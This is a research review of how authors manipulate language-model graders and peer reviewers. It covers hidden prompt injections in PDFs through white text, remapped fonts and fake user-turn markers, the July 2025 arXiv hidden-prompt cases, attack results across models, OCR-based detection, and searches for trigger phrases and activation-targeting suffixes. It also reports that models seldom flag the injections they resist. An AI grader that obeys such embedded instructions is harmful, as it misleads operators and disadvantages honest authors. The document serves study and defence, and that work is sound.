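# How authors can manipulate language models that grade their text, and how to test for it

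## How a language model grades a document, and what its author can change

A large language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text. People also use these models to assess writing. They give the model a document and instructions, and it returns a score, a verdict, a ranking or a written appraisal. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge", and a model used this way is a grader. Most of the research is on graders that compare other language models' answers, a job for which human raters are slow and expensive. The same method works on papers, essays, job applications and company reports, whose writers may know or guess that a model will read them.

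Scientific reviewing is a well-documented case. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) attached one clearly labelled AI review to every main-track paper that reached full review at its 2026 conference, 22,977 in all. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced the reviews in under a day for less than a dollar each. The AI reviews gave no score or recommendation, each paper also had at least two human reviews, and people made the decisions. Of the reviewers and committee members who answered a survey, 13.8% agreed that the AI review had changed their view of the paper and 55.6% disagreed. Some respondents worried that authors would start to optimise papers for AI preferences.

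Reviewers also use models unofficially. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Liang and colleagues that, for most of the conferences and journals they studied, 7–15% of reviews showed AI use beyond grammar correction. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests a commercial grader that Alibaba Cloud runs behind a public interface. A school marking essays, an employer screening applications or an analyst reading company filings can build a similar grader from an ordinary model and a page of instructions.

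### From file to score

When a student submits an essay as a PDF, software first has to convert the file into something the model can process, and this changes the document. The AAAI organisers found that the model misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF, so they ran a text-recognition program over every paper and gave the model the transcript as well. Hatzel and colleagues gave their graders only a transcript, which included each figure's caption but not the figure. OpenAI's file reader passes on both the text stored in a PDF and an image of each page, so hidden text that no human reader would notice may also reach the model.

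The operator then inserts the document into a prompt, the full text that the model receives. Li and colleagues took apart nine widely used grading prompts and found six kinds of component:

- a role, such as an impartial judge
- the instruction to score or to compare
- an instruction to write an answer of its own before grading
- the criteria, or rubric
- a demand for an explanation
- the format of the rating

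All nine contained an instruction to score or compare. Only five stated any criteria, two required an explanation, and one had the model answer the question itself first.

The model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the prompt asks for a whole number from 1 to 10, the score is the token the model produces at that point, usually the most probable one. An author who wants full marks therefore aims for a text that makes "10" the most probable token there. A short program then finds the number in the output and stores it. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) add in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* that operators may also average several runs or recalibrate the scores at this stage.

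Some systems use more steps. AAAI's system ran separate passes over a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, and included the results of earlier passes in each later prompt. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The extra steps give the system chances to catch a mistake, but an early misjudgement can also affect later steps.

### Pointwise, pairwise and reference-based grading

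A model can score one text alone (pointwise grading), choose the better of two (pairwise grading), or rank more than two. The order of the texts can affect the choice, so careful operators run each pair twice, once in each order.

Reference-based grading compares the text with another text about the same item. The reference may be a teacher's model answer or, for a review of a scientific paper, another person's review of that paper. A grader can be both pointwise and reference-based, for example when it scores one essay with the model answer in its prompt. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE also use references, but they count overlapping words, whereas a language model can match points that are worded differently.

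### Why a document can influence more than its content should

A language model receives the operator's grading instructions and the essay as one sequence of tokens. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with SQL injection, in which attackers typed commands into web forms and the database executed them. Programmers solved that problem with queries that keep commands and data separate, so that the database can never run the data. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from everything before it. In one of his examples, a candidate hides a line of text in a CV, addressed to the recruitment system that scores it. An instruction placed inside a document in this way is called a prompt injection.

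Developers usually mark the boundary with tags that label each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user or an outside source (*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, 2026). The model can ignore commands in a passage it recognises as outside data, but this recognition is learned and sometimes fails. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also concludes that delimiters and role labels are useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

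An author can also raise a score without inserting instructions for the grader, because many graders learn from comparisons between answers. Annotators choose the better of two answers, and training adjusts the model until the chosen answer tends to get the higher score. In the standard formulation, the probability that annotators choose answer 1 is σ(s₁ − s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the model's scores and σ converts their difference into a value between 0 and 1. The formula has no separate term for quality, and any feature more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones helps predict the choice, so the model may learn to score that feature highly whether or not it made the answers better.

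Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested for this effect in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025). In a sample of 2,500 training examples, when only one of two answers used list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Models trained on such data chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs that the researchers had rewritten to differ in structure. The gap overstates the problem, because the two percentages come from different texts and people who judged the rewritten pairs also leaned towards structure. A fairer comparison uses the same rewritten pairs for people and models. Averaged over five features (length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), having more of the feature correlated at −0.12 with human choices and at +0.36 with a model's. *WorldPM* (2025) found that reliance on style declines as models and their training data grow, so the size of the effect in one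 model is a poor guide to its size in later models.

### What the author controls and what the author knows

The author controls the whole document, including parts that no human will look at. As in most experiments, the author in Li and colleagues' study cannot edit the grading prompt, alter the model, intercept data in transit or see rival texts. Encryption and digital signatures don't help the operator here, because the submission comes from the person entitled to make it.

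Authors differ far more in what they know about the grader. An applicant writing to an unfamiliar company may know nothing about it and can only try what tends to work on graders in general. A student who gets marks back on drafts can keep whichever version scored higher. An author who guesses what sort of model is in use can practise on a similar one, and one who has the model itself can use a search program to test thousands of variants on it. More knowledge does not guarantee a better result. In Li and colleagues' tests, which capped the computing effort, a fixed piece of text written without any feedback beat every search method.

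Authors who submit to AAAI have partial knowledge of its system. The organisers withheld the exact prompts to make it harder to tailor papers to them, but published the model's name, its settings, and the purpose and order of every prompt. Anyone submitting to a later conference that kept the system could use these details to build a rough copy of it.

### Error, bias, manipulation and improvement

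Take a student essay on the causes of the French Revolution that deserves 7 out of 10.

A grader makes an error if it gives the same document 6 on one run and 8 on the next, or misreads a table and marks the document down. Calling these errors assumes there is a correct mark, and for many documents people do not agree on one. Hatzel and colleagues studied 984 papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review, the main reviewing platform in computational linguistics, and found that different human reviewers' overall scores for the same paper correlated at only 0.264, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none.

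Grader bias is a consistent error in one direction, so averaging repeated runs does not remove it. Suppose a grader scores the same essay one point higher with subheadings than without them. A student who always uses subheadings benefits without intending to influence the grader.

Manipulation begins when the student suspects that the model rewards subheadings and adds them to get a higher mark. The essay's facts and arguments stay the same, but its score rises from 7 to 8. Suppose the student had instead gone to the library and added figures for bread prices in 1789, which the argument needed. The essay would have improved, and its score would also have risen from 7 to 8. We therefore can't tell from the score alone which change the student made.

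Telling them apart requires measuring the content separately. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines a manipulation as a change designed to raise the score without adding new evidence relevant to the task. The opposite, a degradation, removes relevant information and so should lower the score. Li and colleagues quantify this by putting the change in the grader's score on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracting the change in a separate measure of content quality. The result for the subheadings is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1. For the bread prices, it is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 if the content measure rises from 0.7 to 0.8.

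The subtraction is only as accurate as the content measure. For summaries and translations, Li and colleagues automatically compared each output with a reference text, and this measure correlated at 0.868 with human ratings of correctness on 200 outputs. Where they had no reliable measure, they treated the content as unchanged, so an actual improvement in content would count as manipulation.

Some edits are hard to classify under any rule. If the student reorders the paragraphs to make the argument easier to follow, a teacher might call the essay better. But the new version adds no information, and Xu and colleagues count this kind of rewriting as manipulation. Invented bread prices cause the opposite problem, because a content measure that counts new figures without checking them will record an improvement. Hatzel and colleagues handle this by separating the edits in advance, allowing one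 simulated author to make only cosmetic changes and another to fabricate results.

### Measuring the effect

Suppose five students each add subheadings and change nothing else.

| Essay | Teachers' mark | Grader's score before | Grader's score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| E | 8 | 8 | 9 |

The average score change across the five essays is (1 + 2 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 1 point.

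A one-point change means more when essay scores vary little than when they vary a lot. The standardised mean difference, d, accounts for this by dividing the average change by the spread of the scores. The spread is √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/2), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the scores before and after. Here the average change is 1 and the variances are 2.5 and 2.0, so the spread is 1.5 and d = 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

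The attack success rate is the share of attempts that changed the result as intended. If the aim was to raise the score, the rate is 80%, because four of the five scores rose. If the aim was to reach a pass mark of 6, the rate is 40%, because only A and B went from fail to pass. In pairwise grading, Li and colleagues count how often the grader fails to choose the better text after the worse one has been manipulated. A grader that picked at random would fail 50% of the time even without manipulation, so this rate needs to be compared with the failure rate on unmanipulated texts.

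Rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) measures how closely the grader's ordering of the essays matches the teachers', from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Before the change, the grader swaps only A and B, and ρ is 0.90. Afterwards, A, B and C are tied, and ρ is 0.89. Every essay now passes and the average has risen by one point, but ρ has hardly changed.

Operators commonly choose a grader for its agreement with human ratings, but a grader that agrees relatively well with them can still be manipulated. Xu and colleagues tested four language-model graders, all of which were given references, on peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. GPT-5-mini agreed best with human ratings on three of the four datasets that had them, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.63. Manipulations still raised its average score by a statistically significant amount in 19 of 30 tests, and that count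 ranged from 18 to 26 across the four graders. Some of the effects were small: rewriting reviews from a 2026 machine-learning conference without adding facts raised GPT-5-mini's scores by an effect size (d) of 0.17 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.25.

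## Instructions hidden in the document

The most direct way to influence a grader is to tell it what score to give. Human readers would notice a request for top marks, so authors who try this usually hide the instruction. Job applicants have put white text in their résumés to deceive screening software, as Lin describes in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2026). Most research, however, is on scientific papers in PDF form.

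### How hidden text reaches the grader

A PDF usually stores text as character codes, along with the font, size, colour and position of each stretch. A viewer uses all of this to draw the page, while a text extractor keeps the characters and typically drops the colour and size. White letters on a white background are therefore invisible on the page but appear as ordinary words in the extracted text, as do letters too small to notice. Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT*, a study of hidden prompts in conference papers, also describe text hidden outside the visible page or underneath another layer.

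Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, hid instructions in visible text by altering a font. Every font contains a table that links character codes to the shapes on the page. They changed this table so that the codes for an instruction produced the shapes of a harmless line, such as a copyright notice. A person reading the page sees the notice, but anyone who copies the line, and any program that extracts it, gets the instruction.

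Some programs drop hidden text when they convert a PDF. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, placed a sentence above a paper's title in black, white and tiny type, and checked which programs passed it on. ChatGPT and the extraction library PyMuPDF passed on all three versions. Google's Gemini web service passed on only the black text, probably because it worked from an image of the page. Mistral's optical character recognition (OCR) service passed on all three when Keuper gave it the PDF, but only the black text when he gave it an image. An operator who relies on OCR to remove hidden text therefore has to check that the program reads the page image rather than the text stored in the file.

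Once the text is extracted from the file, a sentence that was white on the page looks like any other sentence in the paper, and the model receives it in the same input as the grading instructions. The model may still treat the sentence as part of the paper rather than as an instruction, depending partly on how the author presents it.

In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) hid a request in papers that the review use certain Cyrillic letters. Before the request, they put an imitation of the marker that opens a user's turn, so that the request would seem to come from the reviewer. GPT-4o complied in 90% of its reviews of one paper and 95% of its reviews of another. Without the marker, compliance fell to 0% and 5%. In an earlier check, the model had confirmed that hidden text without a marker was there, so the marker apparently led it to follow a request it could already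 read.

### The arXiv manuscripts of July 2025

Researchers post papers on the website arXiv, often before peer review. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that some of these papers contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Lin searched for typical phrases on 7 July and found 18 such papers, one more than the newspaper had reported. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The remaining three contained an outline for the whole review, with major strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Many of the prompts were identical or nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another.

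The true number is probably higher. Lin could only find phrases he knew to look for, and he would have missed any hidden prompt that an author included in a conference submission but deleted before posting the paper online. Lin found no cases on four other preprint sites or in published, peer-reviewed papers.

Some authors defended the practice. Many conferences and journals forbid reviewers from using language models, but some reviewers use them anyway. In *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, one author whose paper had been rejected from a conference because of a hidden prompt compares such prompts to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch the colleague who has been stealing it. The prompt has no effect if reviewers follow the rules.

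The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected this argument in a July 2025 statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. The organisers wrote that an author who offers a reviewer a bribe is guilty of misconduct, even though the reviewer isn't allowed to accept it. Lin objects to the wording of the prompts. Someone who wanted to expose a reviewer could hide an instruction to review a different paper, which wouldn't benefit the author, but the prompts in all 18 papers favoured their authors.

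This objection doesn't rule out all hidden prompts. Collu and colleagues tested three uses: making the model fail to produce a review, marking the review so that the authors can recognise it, and raising the rating. The first two could discourage or expose a reviewer who breaks the rules, but the third does neither, because the reviewer submits a favourable review and the author has no reason to complain.

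Hidden instructions can also harm other authors, because conferences have limited space and a paper that gains a place may take it from another. In *Are We There Yet?*, Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) simulated this with data from the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations. When they replaced 5% of the human reviews with manipulated model reviews, 12% of the papers in the top 30% lost their place there. Model reviews without manipulation also changed the ranking, but less. Where the organisers run an AI reviewer themselves, as AAAI did for its 2026 conference, a hidden prompt can influence a review that the rules allow.

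Conferences have since written rules for these cases. In a 2025 statement, ICML called a hidden prompt scientific misconduct if the author intended it to obtain a favourable review, but accepted prompts that only detect whether reviewers use models. ICML's rules for 2026, set out in *Peer-review Ethics*, forbid any attempt at prompt injection. The organisers may reject all submissions by the same author without review, even if some of the co-authors did not know about the prompt. The author on the APA blog, for example, had not told the co-authors. ICLR treats a hidden prompt that leads to a positive model-written review as a form of collusion. Organisers can also use the technique themselves. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML planted hidden markers in 2026 to catch reviewers who broke its rules on language models.

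### Early experiments

Ye and colleagues tested hidden prompts more than half a year before the arXiv cases became public. They added instructions in tiny white text after the conclusions of papers submitted to ICLR 2024, specifying which strengths the model should emphasise and which minor weaknesses it should mention. They then generated reviews of the original and altered papers and compared the points in the two sets of reviews.

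With the hidden text, about 92% of the points the researchers planned to inject appeared in the model's reviews, compared with about 3% without it. The share of points in the model's reviews that human reviewers had also raised fell from 53% to 16%.

The best-known result from this study is a rise in the average rating from 5.34 to 7.99 on a ten-point scale. These ratings came from a second model, not the reviewing model. Ye and colleagues trained it on real reviews and their ratings to estimate a rating from a review's text, then applied it to both sets of reviews. The rise therefore measures how much more favourable the text of the reviews was by this model's estimate. The comparison of points is more direct evidence that the hidden text controlled what the reviews contained.

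Keuper asked ten models directly for ratings of 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. He converted the papers to plain text and told each model that the conference accepts fewer than 25% of papers. Each model reviewed the papers under three conditions: with no injection, with a short passage praising the paper and asking for high scores, and with a passage condemning it and asking for low ones. Keuper put the passage before the converted text rather than hiding it in the PDF, so his main experiment tests whether models follow an injection that has already reached them.

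The table shows the share of ratings that favoured acceptance, including borderline acceptance. The share for human reviewers of the same papers was 43%.

| Model | No injection | Favourable injection | Change in points | Unfavourable injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | +46 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | +15 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | +6 | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94% | 99% | +5 | 0% |
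| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | +1 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | +1 | 47% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | +1 | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | +3 | 13% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12% | 14% | +2 | 17% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 6% | 5% | −1 | 5% |

Keuper writes in his abstract that many models are biased towards acceptance, with rates above 95%. In his results, only two of the ten models exceeded 95% without an injection, and two more reached 94%. The bias is still large compared with human reviewers, whose acceptance rate was 43%.

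The last three models hardly reacted to either passage, but this is weak evidence that they can resist an attack, because between 56% and 70% of their ratings were numbers not on the conference's scale, such as 4. Keuper suggests that models that follow instructions precisely may also be easier to manipulate. However, a model that cannot follow the rating instructions is of little use as a grader.

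Collu and colleagues tested chat services that a hurried reviewer might use. They asked four researchers to write the prompts they would use to get a review, and selected 26 papers that ICLR had rejected. GPT-4o reviewed each paper ten times with each of the four prompts, both in its original form and with hidden text. The average rating was 7.93 out of 10 without hidden text. It rose to 9.79 when the hidden text expressed a wish for acceptance and the highest scores, and to 9.01 when it told the model to act as a reviewer who wants the paper accepted.

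They tried the same two injections on other models, with only two papers. The average rating from OpenAI's o3 rose from 6.40 to 9.39 with the first injection and 8.22 with the second, and from Gemini 2.5 Flash it rose from 7.23 to 7.78 and 8.19. Because of usage limits, they didn't test Claude Sonnet 4 for inflated ratings, only whether hidden text could stop it from reviewing by making the user appear suicidal. In all 40 trials, Claude offered help and wrote no review.

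### Why two studies seem to disagree

Before designing their own injections, Collu and colleagues had tried one of the prompts from the arXiv papers. They hid it in two rejected papers and asked GPT-4o for five reviews of each paper with the prompt and five without it. With the prompt, one paper's average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7, and the other's stayed at 8.0. Every review still listed weaknesses, although the prompt included an instruction not to.

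They later tested all five wordings from arXiv that Lin had listed at the time, on the same two papers, with four reviewing prompts and ten repetitions. The ratings did not differ measurably from those without an injection (p = 0.83, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 83% of the time). They concluded that the prompts found on arXiv had not meaningfully affected peer review. A month later, Keuper reported that very simple injections were highly effective.

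The baselines explain part of the conflict. In the first test, GPT-4o gave rejected papers 8.3 and 8.0 out of 10 without the hidden prompt and 8.7 and 8.0 with it, an average increase of only 0.2 points. Someone who saw only the second pair of scores might credit the prompt for them. Keuper's results would mislead in the same way without the first column of his table. Six models favoured acceptance in 99% or 100% of their ratings after a favourable injection, but the increase ranged from 1 to 46 percentage points.

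A high baseline can also hide an effect. Without an injection, Mistral Medium favoured acceptance in 99% of its ratings, so an injection could raise that share by at most one percentage point. The unfavourable passage cut the share to 0%, which shows that the model did follow injected instructions. It therefore helps to test a grader in both directions, even though no author would want a lower score.

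However, GPT-4o's high ratings can't fully explain why the arXiv prompts failed to raise scores. A baseline of 7.93 left room to gain at most 2.07 points, and Collu and colleagues' most effective injection gained 1.86, or 90% of that.

The remaining explanation is how the studies delivered and worded the injections. Keuper's passage came first in the user's message and contained requests for things a reviewer might want anyway, such as a strong effort to point out strengths. Most of the arXiv prompts included a command to ignore earlier instructions, which conflicted with a request to list strengths and weaknesses. Collu and colleagues suspect that this conflict, and the lack of an imitation marker, made the prompts ineffective. The reviewer's request can also matter. In Lin's trials, hidden prompts did not change the output when he explicitly asked for negative or critical comments.

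Models also differed in how they responded to these instructions. This limits what Collu and colleagues can conclude about the arXiv papers, because they tested those papers' prompts only on GPT-4o. Li, Xiong and colleagues later found that an instruction much like the most common arXiv wording raised many ratings by GPT-4o-mini and several Gemini models. A reviewer who used one of these models in 2025 might therefore have received an inflated review, even if GPT-4o users didn't.

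Other studies are harder to interpret because they lack a published baseline. Gharami and colleagues hid instructions in ten accepted and ten rejected papers from ICLR 2025 and had ChatGPT-5.1, Grok and Gemini Pro review them. ChatGPT and Gemini mostly gave ratings between 6 and 8, and most recommendations were "weak accept". The researchers conclude that the attack raised the scores, but they report ratings only for the altered papers. The models might have given ratings between 6 and 8 anyway, since the conference had accepted half of the papers and GPT-4o gave rejected papers an average of nearly 8 without any injection.

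### Which newer models resist

*This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, reports the largest test on grading outside peer review. Models scored 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers from 0 to 10 on a rubric that covered structure, evidence, depth of analysis and similar qualities. The researchers set up the scoring to place most papers near the middle of the scale, so that scores had room to rise.

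Each paper had seven versions. One had no injection, and the other six had either a single sentence or a long paragraph injected at the beginning, middle or end. The models graded every version ten times, for roughly 40,000 trials in total. Both injections told the model to give full marks. The long one also claimed to override all earlier instructions and told the model not to mention the injection.

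Injections raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale, across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Claude's scores barely changed in any condition, and GPT-5.2's changes were too small to matter in practice. But Gemini 3 Pro's scores on the longer papers rose by more than 10 percentage points when the long injection was at the beginning or in the middle, though they did not rise when it was at the end. Injections raised scores from GPT-4o mini, a much older and smaller model, by nearly 20 percentage points on average.

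Li, Xiong and colleagues found a similar divide among reviewers. They tested 12 models on 898 papers from three machine-learning conferences, and used their altered font to insert one instruction at the top of each paper. They then counted how many of the papers that each model had rated below 8 rose to 8 or more with the injection.

GPT-5.4 promoted between 0.3% and 4.9% of these papers, depending on the conference, and Claude Haiku 4.5 promoted between 0% and 7.6%. GPT-5.4-mini promoted none. The three Gemini Flash models in the test promoted between 63% and 71%. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was released in May 2026 and was the newest model in the study, so a recent release date does not guarantee resistance. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini are both among their developers' smaller models, so small models are not always vulnerable.

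These percentages also depend on the baseline. Gemini 3 Flash rated 87% of the ICLR 2025 papers 8 or more without any injection. The instruction raised 63% of the rest to that level, which is only about 8% of all the papers.

Li, Xiong and colleagues also counted negative remarks and found fewer in 39% of Claude Haiku 4.5's reviews after the injection. They take such reductions as a sign that injections soften criticism even when the rating stays the same. But two reviews of the same unaltered paper can also differ in their number of negative remarks. If the count varied at random, the second review would contain fewer in somewhat under half of cases. To separate the injection's effect from this variation, the researchers would need to have the model review each unaltered paper twice.

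An author can't easily predict where an injection will work best. In a follow-up test on Gemini 3 Flash, the instruction worked best at the bottom of the paper, where 87% of the lower-rated papers scored 8 or more. In the Wharton study, the end was the only position where an instruction had no effect on Gemini 3 Pro. The instructions and tasks also differed, so the models may not be the only reason for the difference. On Gemini 3 Flash, repeating the instruction did not reliably help, and changing its wording had the largest effect.

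A model can resist an injection without telling the operator about it. In the Wharton experiment, Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro mentioned the injection in only 1.4% of trials. Claude Opus 4.5, which resisted best, mentioned it in 0.1%. The position of the text also mattered. Models mentioned 4.1% of the injections in the middle of a paper, but only 0.1% of those at the beginning or end.

An operator therefore can't take a lack of warnings as evidence that the documents contain no hidden instructions. Authors also risk little by trying when the grading model doesn't report injections, since a failed attempt has no consequences for them unless someone finds it. If the operator later switches to a less resistant model, the same documents may start to receive inflated scores with no visible sign of the cause. Wanjura and colleagues suggest using another model to review the grading transcripts,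 but that model also reads the hidden text, so authors can try to manipulate it too.

### Comparing the extracted text with the page

An operator can check for hidden text without relying on a grader's judgement. Software extracts the text stored in the PDF, then renders each page as an image and runs OCR on it. The extracted text contains everything a model would receive from the file, while the OCR text contains roughly what a person would see, so words that appear only in the extracted text are probably hidden.

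The method works against all the hiding techniques described above. White or tiny letters are missing from the OCR text. With an altered font, the OCR text contains the copyright notice, while the extracted text contains the instruction.

Because OCR makes mistakes, the software has to compare the texts in small blocks rather than as a whole. Suppose a paper has 10,000 words and OCR misreads 1% of them. The two versions will differ in about 100 words even if the author is honest, and a hidden sentence of 15 words would hardly change the total. But a block of 50 words should contain only about half a misread word on average, so 15 extra words in one block stand out.

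Gharami and colleagues compare documents block by block in this way, then check whether the suspicious text looks like an instruction. The second step helps separate attacks from harmless mismatches, such as an equation that OCR has garbled. Their system correctly classified ten altered and ten clean papers. Ten clean papers are too few to establish the false-positive rate, the share of honest texts that a test wrongly flags. A system that wrongly flagged a quarter of all honest papers would still clear all ten about 6% of the time.

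Gharami and colleagues describe PhantomLint, a tool by Murray that uses the same comparison. In a larger test, Murray ran it on more than 3,000 documents, including all papers from ICML 2025, and reported very few false positives. The tool depends on the quality of the OCR and can be expensive to run on many documents.

A search for suspicious phrases takes less work but is easier to evade. Collu and colleagues split telltale words with hyphens and replaced some letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones. Their hidden request still worked on GPT-4o in 79% of trials, down from 93%. Such changes don't help against the comparison with the page, which checks for text that a reader can't see, whatever it says.

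An operator can also give the grader only the OCR text from the page images. Hidden words then never reach the model, but the model loses the figures and has to work with any OCR errors. AAAI's 2026 system gave its model both a transcript and the PDF, so the transcript would not have kept hidden text out. Replacing the extracted text with OCR text also leaves no record of who tried to manipulate the grader, and a conference needs that record to enforce its rules.

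Neither approach stops an instruction that is visible on the page. Collu and colleagues point out that an author could use very faint letters instead of white ones. If OCR can read them, the two versions of the text match, even though a busy reviewer may overlook the line. The same applies to an instruction in ordinary black type in an appendix that nobody reads. When applicants paste their answers into a web form, there is no page image to compare, so the operator has to look for instructions in the text itself.

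## Trigger phrases and empty answers that earn high scores

Someone who writes a hidden instruction has to guess which wording the grader will follow. A program can instead search for effective wording by adding words to a text, recording the score and keeping the words that raise it. This search produces a trigger phrase, a short string that raises the score of most texts it is added to. The phrase doesn't have to contain a request, and it may make no sense to a person.

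### How a program finds a trigger phrase

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, describe a simple version of this search. Let x be a text, δ a phrase, and s(x + δ) the grader's score when the phrase stands at the end of the text. The program looks for the phrase that maximises

E[s(x + δ)],

the average score over many texts. It averages because the author wants a phrase that also works on texts outside the search, such as next week's essay.

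Where the model's token probabilities are available, the score s is an average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If a grader gives "3" a probability of 0.6 and "4" a probability of 0.4, the expected score is 3.4. A whole-number score would stay at 3 until "4" became the more probable token, but the expected score rises as "4" becomes more likely, so the search can build on small gains.

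Nobody can test every phrase. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 1.6 × 10¹⁷ phrases of four words. A greedy search chooses one word at a time, so it tests only 4 × 20,000 = 80,000 phrases. Suppose the vocabulary has three words and the program practises on three essays, scored from 1 to 5:

| Word added | Essay A | Essay B | Essay C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
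| lantern | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| gravel | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| teaspoon | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The program keeps "gravel", which has the highest average, although "teaspoon" raises essay C's score more. In the next round it tests "gravel lantern", "gravel gravel" and "gravel teaspoon", and it keeps adding words this way until the phrase is long enough. The method can miss good phrases. If "lantern teaspoon" worked only as a pair, the program would never find it, because neither word won the first round.

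Even a greedy search that tests 80,000 phrases on 40 texts needs 3.2 million scores, far more than a student or job applicant could request from someone else's system. Authors therefore have a reason to search on a model they run themselves and hope that the phrase also works on the real grader. This hope is reasonable because models often share training data, methods and designs.

### Transfer to other graders

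Raina and colleagues searched for phrases using FlanT5-XL, a small open model with 3 billion parameters. They used 40 machine-written summaries of news articles and, in a separate search, 24 replies from conversations. They then tested the phrases on other texts and on three other models. All four models are now old. The table shows average scores out of 5 for overall quality, without a phrase and with a four-word phrase.

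| Grader | Summaries, no phrase | Summaries, phrase | Replies, no phrase | Replies, phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-XL (used for the search) | 3.73 | 4.74 | 2.93 | 4.63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.74 | 4.44 | 2.32 | 3.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.92 | 1.83 | 1.57 | 1.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.76 | 3.52 | 2.57 | 2.36 |

On FlanT5-XL, the phrases worked on almost every text. Each article had 16 competing summaries, and adding the phrase moved a summary from the middle of the ranking to an average position of 1.03.

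According to the abstract, transferred phrases can make unseen models give the maximum score whatever the text, but the averages for overall quality are much less dramatic. Llama 2 gave higher scores, Mistral hardly reacted, and GPT-3.5 marked both kinds of text down. Phrase length also mattered. Three words raised GPT-3.5's average for replies from 2.57 to 3.61, but adding the fourth lowered it to 2.36. Raina and colleagues suggest that longer phrases fit the peculiarities of the model used for the search. They also report that phrases transferred better when the graders judged something narrower than overall quality, such as whether a reply continued the conversation.

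Authors who can't see the real grader's scores therefore take a risk, since a phrase that worked in their own tests may lower the mark. But where texts compete for places, a small gain can be enough. Llama 2 gave replies with the phrase an average score of only 3.09, but their average rank was 1.09 out of six. Li and colleagues compared 15 attacks on 10 graders and found no model family that was consistently robust.

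### Pairwise grading resists these phrases better

Raina and colleagues ran the same kind of search on FlanT5-XL as a pairwise grader. Without a phrase, a text's average probability of winning a comparison is 50% by definition. Adding four words raised it to 51.3% for the overall quality of summaries, 53.9% for the overall quality of replies and 57.1% for the factual consistency of summaries.

One possible reason for the grader's resistance is that the phrase has to work against any rival text, rather than in isolation. Another is that the researchers ran each pair in both orders, so a successful phrase had to make the model answer "A" in one run and "B" in the other. They tested the second explanation by keeping the manipulated text in one position and searching again for a phrase. The grader became only slightly easier to fool, if at all, so switching the order explains little of the resistance.

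Pairwise grading costs more. Sixteen texts need 16 pointwise gradings, but 240 comparisons if the operator runs every pair in both orders.

### Searching for internal activity

Many graders write an analysis before they give a score. Search programs built to control the first few tokens of the output are of little use against them, because the score comes later and the author may not know the format. Yamamura and Ganguli avoided this problem in *Fooling LLM graders into giving better grades* (2024) by searching for text that changes the model's internal activity.

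A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations. Yamamura and Ganguli gave Llama 3.1 8B about 1,500 high-school essays on each question and recorded the 4,096 activations in the sixteenth of its 32 layers. They then fitted a linear formula,

f(x) = Wx + b,

where x is the list of activations and f(x) contains one number for each possible score. A higher number means that the model is more likely to give that score. On essays left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.8 to 0.9 with the scores the model went on to give. The correlation was already this strong at the last token of the essay, before the model had written any analysis.

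Each row of W corresponds to one score. The more closely the activations match the row for the top score, the more likely the model is to give full marks. This row was very similar for two essay questions, although the top score was 6 for one and 3 for the other, so it did not represent a particular digit. Yamamura and Ganguli averaged four such rows, from two questions and two grading prompts, into a single target v. They then searched for a suffix that maximized v · x, the match between the target and the activations.

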